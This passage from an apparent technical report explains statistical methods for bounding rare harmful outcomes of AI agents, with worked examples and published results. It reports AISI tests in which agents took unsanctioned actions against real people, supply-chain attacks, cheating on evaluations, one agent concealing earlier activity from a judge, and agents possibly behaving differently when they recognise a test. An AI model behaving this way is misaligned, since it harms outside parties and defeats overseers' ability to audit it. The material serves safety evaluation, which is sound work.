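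The usual estimate of pass^k from n runs with c successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all groups of k runs that contain only successes. If every run was clean, this estimate is 100%, however few runs there were, so the auditor should use the upper bound on p instead. For example, 299 clean runs show only that the probability of 100 further runs all being clean is at least 37%.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured *outcome consistency*, the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that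 larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more.

Rare harm barely changes this measure. If s is the share of clean runs, the two-action agent scores 0.98, while an agent that never causes harm scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs would look almost perfect in an average.

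### Stopping when the result looks good

The 5% error rate applies only if the auditor fixes the plan in advance. An agent whose p is exactly 1% passes a 299-run test 5% of the time. If the auditor discards each failed test and starts again, for up to ten tests in all, the agent has a 40% chance of passing one.

A less obvious version is to keep extending the same test. The auditor plans 299 clean runs, sees a bad one and extends the test to 473 runs, then sees another and extends it to 628. Each plan is valid by itself, but an auditor who moves from one to the next will pass this agent about 9.3% of the time.

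*Sequential tests* allow the auditor to look after every run. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013), in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, describe one that the statistician Abraham Wald devised. The auditor chooses an unacceptable probability and a clearly acceptable one, for example 1% and 0.2%. After each run, the auditor updates the ratio

(probability of the results so far if p = 0.2%) / (probability of the results so far if p = 1%).

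If the auditor accepts an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the agent passes when the ratio reaches 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19. A clean run raises the ratio by about 0.8%, and a bad run divides it by 5. An agent with no bad runs therefore passes after 366 runs, and each bad run means it needs 200 more clean ones. The agent fails if two of the first 36 runs are bad. The error rates do not apply to an agent whose rate of bad runs lies between the two rates being compared, and the two-action agent is about as likely to pass as to fail.

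Evaluators of language models have begun to use similar methods to save money. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch presents optstop, a tool from AISI that keeps testing items whose scores are uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough. The paper reports that the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings without changing the overall conclusions. When harm is rare, stability is a poor reason to stop, because the estimate stays at 0 until the first bad run. The auditor should continue until the upper bound on the rate of harm is low enough, using a bound that stays valid when results are checked repeatedly.

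### Testing many outcomes at once

An audit may cover 20 harms, each with its own 95% bound. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one bound is wrong is about 64%. If they may be dependent, the only general upper limit on that probability is 20 × 5% = 100%.

Legay and colleagues correct for M independent tests by lowering the permitted error rate of each test from α to 1 − (1 − α)^(1/M). With α = 5% and M = 20, the rate for each test is 0.256%, and each harm requires 594 clean runs instead of 299. If the judge checks the same runs for all 20 harms, the errors may not be independent. Dividing α by M is valid whether or not they are, and raises the number of runs only to 597.

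The auditor can avoid the correction by defining one bad outcome as "any of the 20 harms". If none of these harms occurs in 299 runs, the probability of any harm is below 1%, and so is the probability of each one. The auditor has to choose this definition before reading the transcripts, because picking outcomes that never occurred after reading them is in effect testing a very large number of outcomes.

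### A judge that misses bad runs

If the judge recognises a fraction d of bad runs, it flags a run with probability d × p. Dividing a bound on the rate of flagged runs by d therefore gives a bound on p. With a detection rate of 80%, 299 runs without a flag show that p is below 1.25%, and showing that p is below 1% takes 373 such runs.

The auditor also has to measure the judge's detection rate, d, for instance by mixing known bad runs into its workload. Suppose the judge catches all 50 of them. If the auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for this measurement and 2.5% for the main test, d is at least 92.9% and the bound from 299 unflagged runs is 1.3%. This assumes that the planted runs are as hard to recognise as real bad runs. A judge that does well on obvious cases could miss harm that an agent has concealed. During AISI's tests in July 2026, an agent that had been challenged edited its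 earlier activity to make it look harmless.

False alarms make the bound too high but do not invalidate it. In a test of 3 million runs, a judge that wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000 would produce about 300 false alarms. Human reviewers could check that many, as long as they apply the same definition every time.

### When use differs from the test

More test runs do not help if the agent acts differently after release. The agent might recognise a test, or the operator might change the prompt or give it new kinds of task. If the auditor can show that at most a share δ of deployed runs would go differently from the tested ones, then the probability of a bad run after release is at most p + δ. If p is at most 1% and δ is 2%, the bound is 3%. Nobody has a reliable way to measure δ for an agent that may recognise tests. In practice, auditors can test with the deployed settings and real tasks,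 keep counting bad runs after release, and start a new audit after any change.

Unfamiliar situations are easier to measure if the operator keeps logs. Pal and Bhattacharya studied a purchasing log of 251,734 cases and computed its *state-action blind mass*, the share of all decisions whose combination of state and next action has fewer than τ records. In their detailed model with 668 states, this share was 1.65% for τ = 50, 4.6% for τ = 200 and 12.5% for τ = 1,000.

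By the zero-failure formula, a combination with 50 independent records, all of them clean, could still have a probability of harm of up to 5.8%. With 1,000 such records, the limit is 0.3%. Only 1.65% of decisions have fewer than 50 records, but because each case involves several decisions, up to about 9% of cases could include one.

An agent can be in a familiar state and still choose an action that people rarely took there, so counting only states would have missed part of the problem. States with fewer than 1,000 records made up 4.6% of the log, while combinations of state and action with fewer than 1,000 records made up 12.5%.

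Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that takes the most common next action in each state and hands uncertain decisions to a human. At one setting, the agent would hand over no decisions in 42.3% of new cases, but it matched every recorded action without human help in only 16.1% of cases. A mismatch is not necessarily harmful, since the recorded action may not have been the only good one.

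The blind mass is also likely to be too low for a real agent. Pal and Bhattacharya use the same log to estimate how often each combination will occur, so an action that nobody took adds 0 to the blind mass. An LLM agent could take such actions often. To include them, the auditor can record the agent's decisions in a trial and compute the share that falls on combinations with few or no records in the log.

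### Choices that have no known probabilities

Sampling needs a probability for every choice, but the auditor may not know how likely operators, users or attackers are to act in a given way. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a virus in a computer network. The auditor can simulate the virus if it spreads at random with known probabilities. But if it can choose its next target, the infection of a particular computer may be almost certain or very unlikely, depending on those choices.

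In such cases the auditor can sample whole policies. Legay and colleagues call a policy a *scheduler* and represent each one by a single number, its seed. Their program works as follows:

1. It draws a seed at random.
2. Whenever a choice comes up, it combines the seed with the record of all states so far and computes a *hash*, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
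3. It uses the hash to pick the action.
4. It draws the environment's chance events from a separate random generator, which starts afresh in every run.

The same seed therefore always produces the same choice after the same history, so each seed defines a policy that the auditor can run many times to estimate its probability of harm. The program never has to store the policy, which could have more entries than any computer can hold. Fixing the random numbers for all choices in advance would not work, because the tenth choice would then be the same whatever happened in the first nine steps.

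Suppose the operator of the two-action agent can press it to hurry before any step, which raises the probability of the shortcut from 0.001 to 0.1. Nobody knows how often operators will do this. In the worst case, the operator always presses, and 35.7% of runs end in harm. Each seed represents one policy for when to press. For about one seed in 1,000, the policy is to press at each of the first ten steps, and such policies cause harm in about 32% of runs on average. An auditor who tries 1,000 seeds will probably get close to the worst case but is very unlikely to reach it.

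The worst policy in a sample is at most as dangerous as the worst of all policies, so it gives only a lower limit on the worst-case probability. In the example the gap is small because many policies are nearly as bad as the worst. If an attacker instead had to make the right choice at 30 two-way decisions in a row, only about one seed in a billion would succeed. A search of 1,000 seeds would almost certainly find no harm, even if that sequence always caused it.

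D'Argenio and colleagues found that the number of runs the search needs depends on how common near-worst policies are, not on the total number of policies. Their *smart sampling* method uses some of the runs to test many seeds roughly, drops the less dangerous ones and retests the rest with more runs each. Estimating one policy's probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs with the standard formula they use. For a given number of seeds, smart sampling can cut the total number of runs by a factor of more than 1,100.

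Even the lower limit can be too high, because the highest of many estimates usually overstates the true probability. Suppose the auditor tests 10,000 policies with 100 runs each, and every policy has a true probability of 0.5%. The highest observed rate will probably be 5% or more. Legay and colleagues show that without a correction, the highest estimate approaches 1 as the number of policies grows. The auditor can use their correction for the number of tests, or rerun the policy with the highest estimate and compute the lower limit only from the new runs.

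### Two sets of tests at AISI

In AISI's 122 runs of July 2026, the agents had open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of these runs, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the simulation. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the rate of such runs is roughly 4% to 15%.

This interval assumes that all the runs were alike, but the seven models had very different results.

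| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Exact 95% interval if the runs were independent and alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The last row is also weak evidence about any single model, because the five models averaged about nine runs each. With nine clean runs, p could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

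Even runs of the same model differed from one another and were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity, so the number of independent occurrences could be much smaller than the number of bad runs.

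The investigators also defined the bad outcome after the event. AISI had meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, but OpenAI notes that the instructions did not explicitly specify how the agents could use the open internet. The runs prove that the behaviour is possible, but AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is in other settings.

In September, AISI deliberately tested for this kind of behaviour. It reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports complete attacks in 29.2% of Astra's runs, 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of GPT-5.5's.

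Readers cannot compute intervals for these rates without knowing the number of runs. The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, but also 140 and 30 in 480. With 48 runs each, the intervals would be 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, so they would just touch. With 480, Astra's interval would be about 25% to 33%, and Sol's would be far below it. If GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 48 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 6%.

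Several features of the simulation limit how far the rates apply to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly what was in scope, complete attacks still occurred, but only occasionally. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result.

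Three AISI figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a rate depends on the outcome measured and the tasks used. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports the figure for cheating, which AISI defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal.

| What counted as the bad outcome | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action on the live internet, July runs | 2.9% (1 of 35) |
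| Complete attack through other people's software, September simulation | 6.3% |
| Attempted cheating in cybersecurity evaluations | 12.6% |

Changing the set of tasks can even reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation with 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's rate in the simulation is about 0.06%, hundreds of times lower than in AISI's September test. The two results are compatible because the simulation covered a broad range of tasks, while AISI's test created a situation in which agents had gone wrong before.

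## Estimating outcomes too rare to observe

To show that p is below one in a million, an auditor who samples directly needs about 3 million runs without a failure. Several newer methods need far fewer runs. They make the failure artificially common and correct for this afterwards, focus on unfinished runs that seem to be heading for failure, or extrapolate from the riskiest tasks in a small test. All of these methods produce estimates, which can be far too low with no visible sign of a problem.

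### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates p from runs of a different policy, called the *proposal*, which fails more often than the audited policy. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a proposal that gives a positive probability to every failing run the audited policy could produce.
2. The auditor draws n runs from the proposal, and the judge labels them.
3. For each failing run, the auditor divides its probability under the audited policy, P, by its probability under the proposal, Q. The result is the run's weight.
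4. The auditor adds up the weights of the failing runs and divides by n:

estimate of p = (1/n) × sum over the failing runs of P(run) / Q(run).

If the proposal produces some failing run a thousand times as often as the agent does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The run's average contribution is therefore Q × P/Q = P, and summing over all failing runs gives p. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated audits equals p.

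Suppose p is 10^(−4), the proposal fails in 10% of runs, and every failing run has the same weight, 0.001. In 500 runs the auditor expects 50 failures, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 10^(−4). The number of failures varies by chance, so the estimate has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) of √(0.9/50), or about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 runs for the same precision.

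Equal weights are the best case. For the two-action agent, a proposal could choose the shortcut with probability 0.05 instead of 0.001. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the weights because they are the same under both policies. Each shortcut multiplies a run's weight by 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, and each careful step multiplies it by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. A run with three careful steps and then a harmful shortcut has a weight of about 0.023. This proposal causes harm in 21% of its runs and needs about 640 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 20,000 for direct sampling.

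A proposal that fails even more often can be much worse. If it takes the shortcut with probability 0.9, about 98% of its runs end in harm. But 73% of the sampled policy's harmful runs include at least three careful steps, and fewer than 1% of the proposal's runs do. Those few runs have very large weights because each careful step now multiplies the weight by almost 10. With 1,000 runs, the auditor would usually miss most of these rare runs and report less than half the true p.

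### Choosing a proposal for a language model

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adjusting a model's internal activations so that it refused harmful requests less often. They then used two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original model. In *mixing*, the probability of each token is a weighted average of its probabilities under the altered and original models, so the proposal can produce anything that the original can. In *switching*, the altered model generates only the first tokens and the original model finishes the answer. The later tokens have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so they don't change the weight.

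The three remaining settings are the strength of the adjustment, the share of mixing and the switching point. To choose them, the researchers generated answers under randomly chosen settings, weighted the harmful ones as in the formula, and selected the settings that made those weighted answers most probable. They did this on 10% of the queries and used the resulting proposal for all of them.

Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating probabilities near 10^(−4) from 500 answers. They also measured flattery and invented facts on small sets of leading questions, where the reduction in answers needed was larger for the rarer behaviour.

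The evidence for the method is weaker at a probability of 10^(−4) than at 10^(−3), and there is hardly any below that. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per query, and at 10^(−4) that many samples often contain no harmful answer. It also left out queries for which direct sampling found no harmful answer.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events, with independently estimated reference probabilities as low as 10^(−9). They use retrained versions of the model as proposals, and the training needs no examples of the failure. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included.

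The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates for events with probabilities below 10^(−7) were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the reference on average. An event estimated at 10^(−8) could easily have a true probability of 10^(−7). The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because measuring the spread of the estimates takes many repetitions.

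### Copying promising partial runs

*Splitting* methods can leave the model unchanged and choose which of its unfinished outputs to continue. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted one from physics, where researchers use it to simulate rare events such as the folding of proteins. It starts with N empty outputs, each with weight 1/N, and repeats three steps:

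1. The original model extends every output by some tokens.
2. The program groups outputs that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
3. Within each group, it draws a chosen number of outputs at random, in proportion to their weights, and may draw the same one several times. The drawn outputs share the group's total weight equally.

When all outputs are complete, the estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failing ones. A group with little weight can receive many copies, so the program explores it thoroughly without giving it more total weight.

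A small tree shows why this keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose an output begins in a common way with probability 3/4 and in an unusual way with probability 1/4. It then fails with probability 0.02 after the common beginning and 0.1 after the unusual one, so the true failure probability p is 3/4 × 0.02 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Suppose also that there are four outputs, each with weight 1/4, and that three begin in the common way and one in the unusual way.

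With sensible groups, the program duplicates the unusual output, giving each copy a weight of 1/8, and keeps two common outputs, each with a weight of 3/8. The expected estimate is 2 × 1/8 × 0.1 + 2 × 3/8 × 0.02 = 0.04.

A bad grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shift its average. Suppose the program groups the unusual output with one common output, keeps one of the two with equal probability, and gives it weight 1/2. This group contributes 1/2 × (0.1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.03 on average. The other two common outputs become three, each with weight 1/6, and contribute 0.01, so the expected total is still 0.04. But the first group's expected contribution is now 0.05 if the program keeps the unusual output and 0.01 if it doesn't, so single estimates vary more.

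Liu and colleagues tried two signals for grouping, a toxicity score and the model's internal activations. The score is informative only once much of the text exists, but the activations can be informative early on, so the hybrid version uses the activations first and switches to the score later. In one test, a small story-writing model continued a story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers partial outputs with a learned guide. The first row of the table is calculated from the reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000.

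| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between estimates (per 100,000) | Share of estimates equal to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
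| Weighted Ensemble, a hybrid version | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |

The hybrid version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while the other methods' estimates varied more than direct sampling's would have. Even for the hybrid, the standard deviation exceeds the probability being estimated, so a single estimate is unreliable. The averages are weak evidence about which method is more accurate, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000.

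Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. For three categories, with failure rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the hybrid's average over five repetitions differed from the reference by 14%, 16% and 26%. These errors were smaller than those of either competing method. Direct sampling with the same total number of answers would have had typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so these failures were too common to show an advantage over it.

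Splitting would hardly help with the two-action agent, because every unfinished run has the same 0.498% probability of ending in harm. The method suits failures that build up in stages.

### Splitting inside the model

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of thresholds. The program scores a population of samples by how close they are to failure, discards the lowest and copies the rest. It changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that puts a copy below the threshold, then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each threshold. If a tenth pass at each of nine levels, the estimate is 0.1^9 = 10^(−9).

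Small random changes are easier to make to numbers than to text, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply the method to the activations from which a model computes its next token. They estimate how often the model outputs a particular token when the input is random and the model always picks its most probable token. An audit of a sampled policy differs because it concerns randomness in the agent's choices.

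On models with one to four layers and events with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), importance sampling over input texts often found no failures and so estimated the probability as 0. The splitting method did so less often, but it is unbiased only if the distribution the researchers fitted to the activations is correct. It may also find some activations that no real text produces.

A competing method that tends to overestimate scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. An auditor may prefer overestimates, but a method that tends to overestimate can still underestimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their own method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

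Another approach, described in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), is to start from a complete text and propose one edit after another, accepting or rejecting each so that the rare event comes up more often. In tests by Yang and colleagues, this approach found no examples of events with a probability below about 10^(−5). They attribute this to the small edits, which make it hard to move from one kind of text to a very different one.

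### From tested queries to a deployment

An estimate for one query may not hold when the query is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 × 10^(−7) probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst rewording, the estimate was 0.28, about two million times higher.

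The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the effect of rewording is large. Llama-3.1-8B answered each request in a subset of 100 requests 100 times, and at least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4, the figures were 5% and 31%. An auditor therefore has to estimate the risk over the whole range of queries that users will send.

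Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They first measure the probability p of the bad outcome for each test query and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p).

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line among the highest scores. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

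Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 has 10^(−4). Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing dangerous chemical or biological information, because a single pass of the model gives it exactly. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.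 In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained a key term, and the forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether at least one query would produce such an answer with a probability above 0.5.

Deployments in these tests had at most a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation. An operator who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion in deployment would have to extend the line a thousand times further than anyone has checked. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Attackers who change their wording after each refusal violate this assumption, and the rewording results suggest how much that could matter.

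Angell and colleagues' estimates can supply the per-query probabilities. They used 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But if they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every query in the 70% closely resembled one in the 30%, which made prediction much easier than it would be in a real deployment.

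### Why an unbiased estimate is not an upper bound

Suppose the true failure probability p is 10^(−4) and a failure can happen by two routes, each with probability 5 × 10^(−5). Under the proposal, 10% of runs fail by the first route and one in a million by the second. In 500 runs, the auditor sees about 50 failures, all by the first route and each with a weight of 0.0005. The estimate is therefore about 5 × 10^(−5), half the true value. Its apparent relative error is 13%, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.7 × 10^(−5) to 6.3 × 10^(−5) and excludes the true value.

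About one audit in 2,000 does include a run that fails by the second route. This run has a weight of 50, which raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The other 1,999 audits give half the true risk. The rare overestimates offset these underestimates, so the method is unbiased, with an average estimate of exactly 10^(−4).

Researchers who test physical systems such as self-driving cars have studied this problem for years. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that a proposal that misses one of the main failure regions can cause systematic, undetected underestimation. Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models when they reused samples after widening their definition of a toxic story. The wider definition raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, but the two methods with proposals built for the narrow definition gave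 about 11 and 12 in 100,000, roughly 40% of the new value. Weighted Ensemble gave between 28 and 33 because it had sampled from the original model throughout. An auditor who changes the definition of the bad outcome therefore needs a new proposal.

An unbiased estimate of an outcome's probability p gives a lower bound on p if the estimate is never negative. Such an estimate can exceed 20p in at most 5% of audits, since otherwise its average would be above p. So p is at least a twentieth of the estimate, with 95% confidence. No similar argument gives an upper bound, because the estimate can be 0 in almost every audit and still average p.

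The auditor could draw half of the runs from the original policy to guard against routes to failure that the proposal never takes, but only that half provides evidence about those routes. If 500 of 1,000 runs come from the original policy and none fails by such a route, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the probability of failing that way, the same bound that 500 runs would give without importance sampling.

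To do better, the auditor has to prove that no failing run has a weight above some limit C. Then p is at most C times the proposal's failure rate. For example, suppose the two-action agent must stop after 20 steps, and the proposal takes the shortcut with probability 0.05. The largest possible weight of a failing run is then 0.052, for a run whose only shortcut is at the last step. The proposal fails in at most 21% of runs, so p is at most 1.1%. This is a sound upper bound, about two and a half times the true value of 0.44% for runs of that length. Nobody has such a limit for an LLM agent.

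In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) get an upper bound another way. They train a classifier to mark out a set that contains every failure along with some safe cases, then estimate the probability of that larger set. The bound is guaranteed only if a failing situation still fails when any of its conditions becomes more extreme. This assumption can be reasonable for distances and speeds in a driving test, but texts and commands have no order from less to more extreme.

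### Checks an auditor can run

The *effective sample size* shows whether a few failing runs dominate the estimate:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Fifty failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 50. If 49 have a weight of 0.0005 and one has a weight of 0.0255, the estimate from 500 runs is still 10^(−4), but the effective sample size is only 3.8 because one run supplies about half of the total weight. The effective sample size is also low for the proposal that takes the shortcut 90% of the time. Its 1,000 runs include about 980 failures, but their effective sample size is only around 40.

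Yang and colleagues point out that the effective sample size describes only the weights the auditor has observed. In the example with two routes, it would be 50, which could falsely reassure the auditor. To look for missed routes, the auditor can build several proposals in different ways and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ by more than their errors can explain, at least one proposal is missing something. Similar estimates are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, especially if all the proposals were designed around the same known failures.

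The auditor can also test the whole procedure on events common enough to count directly. Lowering the threshold of the harm score may raise an event's probability from 10^(−6) to 10^(−2), so that 10,000 direct runs give about 100 cases. If the procedure estimates this probability wrongly, its estimates for rarer events can't be trusted. A correct estimate is encouraging, though the rarest failures may arise differently from the common ones. Sorting the failures from direct runs by type also helps, because any type that the proposal never produces is a route to failure that it missed.

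None of this corrects the judge's false alarms, which importance sampling counts as failures. Someone has to review the flagged runs with the largest weights, since they affect the estimate most.

### Long runs with tools

The experiments with language models covered single answers or single tokens. Agent runs are much longer, and the weight of a run is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the proposal's token probabilities differ from the original's by about 3%, randomly and independently. The variation in the weights then multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.5 after 1,000 tokens and by about 8,000 after 10,000 tokens. Switching back to the original model early avoids most of this growth, but then the proposal can only bring about failures that begin near the start.

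Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns. It multiplies the ratios from all the turns, and a simulated user writes the replies. They didn't test the formula, and their experiments excluded models that write out their reasoning. For those models, the reasoning tokens would also enter the weight. For an agent with tools, the environment's responses cancel out of the ratio only if the environment reacts the same way to the same actions under both policies. The auditor also needs the token probabilities of both models and, for Angell and colleagues' method, access to the model's internals.

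Weighted Ensemble can work without that access if the auditor groups runs by visible events. For an agent that might steal data, the groups could be "has found a password", "has logged in" and "has opened the database". A poor choice of events only makes the estimate less precise. But the method copies unfinished runs, so the auditor must also copy the files, accounts and servers that the agent has changed. An auditor can save and restore a virtual machine, but not a live website or a person who has already read the agent's email.

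Importance sampling also requires an isolated environment, because an agent that wipes the disk in 10% of runs under the proposal distribution would otherwise wipe a real one.

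## How repeated attempts and search change the bound

The bounds and estimates so far describe one run of the sampled policy. But operators often run an agent again when it fails, generate several solutions and keep the best one, or let it search through many courses of action. Some of these procedures can multiply p by at most the number of attempts, while others can turn a one-in-a-million outcome into a common one.

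### Branches that act and branches that are only simulated

The auditor first has to find out which branches have real effects. If the server agent attempts a repair on five real servers, each attempt can wipe a disk. If it instead makes the attempts on five copies of one server and applies only the attempt that worked best, the other four do no damage.

For the two-action agent, five real runs cause harm with a probability of about 2.5%. If it instead tries five runs on copies and picks one, the probability depends on how it chooses. An agent that always recognises a wiped disk picks a harmful run only when all five are harmful, and the probability of that is about three in a trillion. If the agent prefers harmful runs, perhaps because a forced reset looks fast, the probability is 2.5% again.

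A branch is simulated only if nothing in it reaches the outside world. An agent that sends an email or logs in to a live website during a trial run has acted, even if it later discards that run. The auditor should count a branch as carried out unless the records show that it stayed inside the simulation.

A simulated branch can also end differently when the agent carries it out, because the real environment may not respond as the simulated one did. If the agent drafts several plans and executes one, the relevant p is the probability that drafting a single plan and executing it causes harm.

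### Repeated runs

The formula for N independent runs, 1 − (1 − p)^N, has a simple upper limit:

probability of at least one bad outcome in N runs ≤ Np.

This follows from counting harmful runs over many repetitions of the whole set of N runs. Each run is harmful with probability p, so a set contains Np harmful runs on average. Every set with any harm contains at least one, so the share of sets with harm cannot exceed Np.

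For ten runs of the two-action agent, the exact figure is 4.9% and the limit is 5.0%. For 100 runs, the exact figure is 39% and the limit is 50%. For 1,000 runs, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

The proof uses only the probability of harm in each run, so it also covers runs that are not independent, including those that tend to go wrong together. If the runs have different probabilities, the limit is the sum of those probabilities, or N times their average.

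Unlike the exact formula, the limit Np therefore still holds when p is an average over different tasks. Suppose the probability of harm is 0 on one task and 50% on another, an average of 25%. If the agent does each task once, the probability of harm is 50%. With p = 25% and N = 2, the exact formula gives 43.75%, which is too low, while Np gives 50%.

An auditor can estimate the results of repeated attempts at the same tasks by modeling how the tasks differ. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful query its own probability that an attack succeeds. It assumes these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits the distribution to a small number of attempts per query.

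For example, suppose the success probability per attempt varies across queries according to a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 199, which has a mean of 0.5%. The expected share of queries with at least one success in N attempts is N / (N + 199). This is 33% for 100 attempts and 83% for 1,000, while the formula with a single p of 0.5% gives 39% and 99%. Predictions made this way are estimates, because a few attempts per query reveal little about the queries with very small probabilities.

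### Choosing one of several finished runs

*Best-of-N* sampling generates N answers or runs, scores them and uses the one with the highest score. If the runs are simulated, only the chosen one can do harm. It can be harmful only if at least one of the N runs was harmful, so the probability of harm is again at most Np. This bound holds for any selection rule, including one an attacker designed to pick the harmful run.

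Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that a particular run wins. Let F be the probability that a sampled run scores no higher than this run, and let G be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two runs have the same score, then

probability that the run wins = F^N − G^N.

A run is selected if it is among the N sampled runs and none of them scores higher. Let F be the probability that one sampled run scores no higher than this run, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. The probability of selection is then F^N − G^N, and F − G is the run's probability under the sampled policy. Since F and G are at most 1, F^N − G^N is at most N(F − G), so selection makes no run more than N times as probable.

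Only the highest-scoring runs become more probable by close to this factor. With N = 4, a rare run at the top of the ranking becomes about four times as probable, and one in the middle becomes half as probable. Whether best-of-N increases or reduces harm therefore depends on where the scorer ranks the harmful runs.

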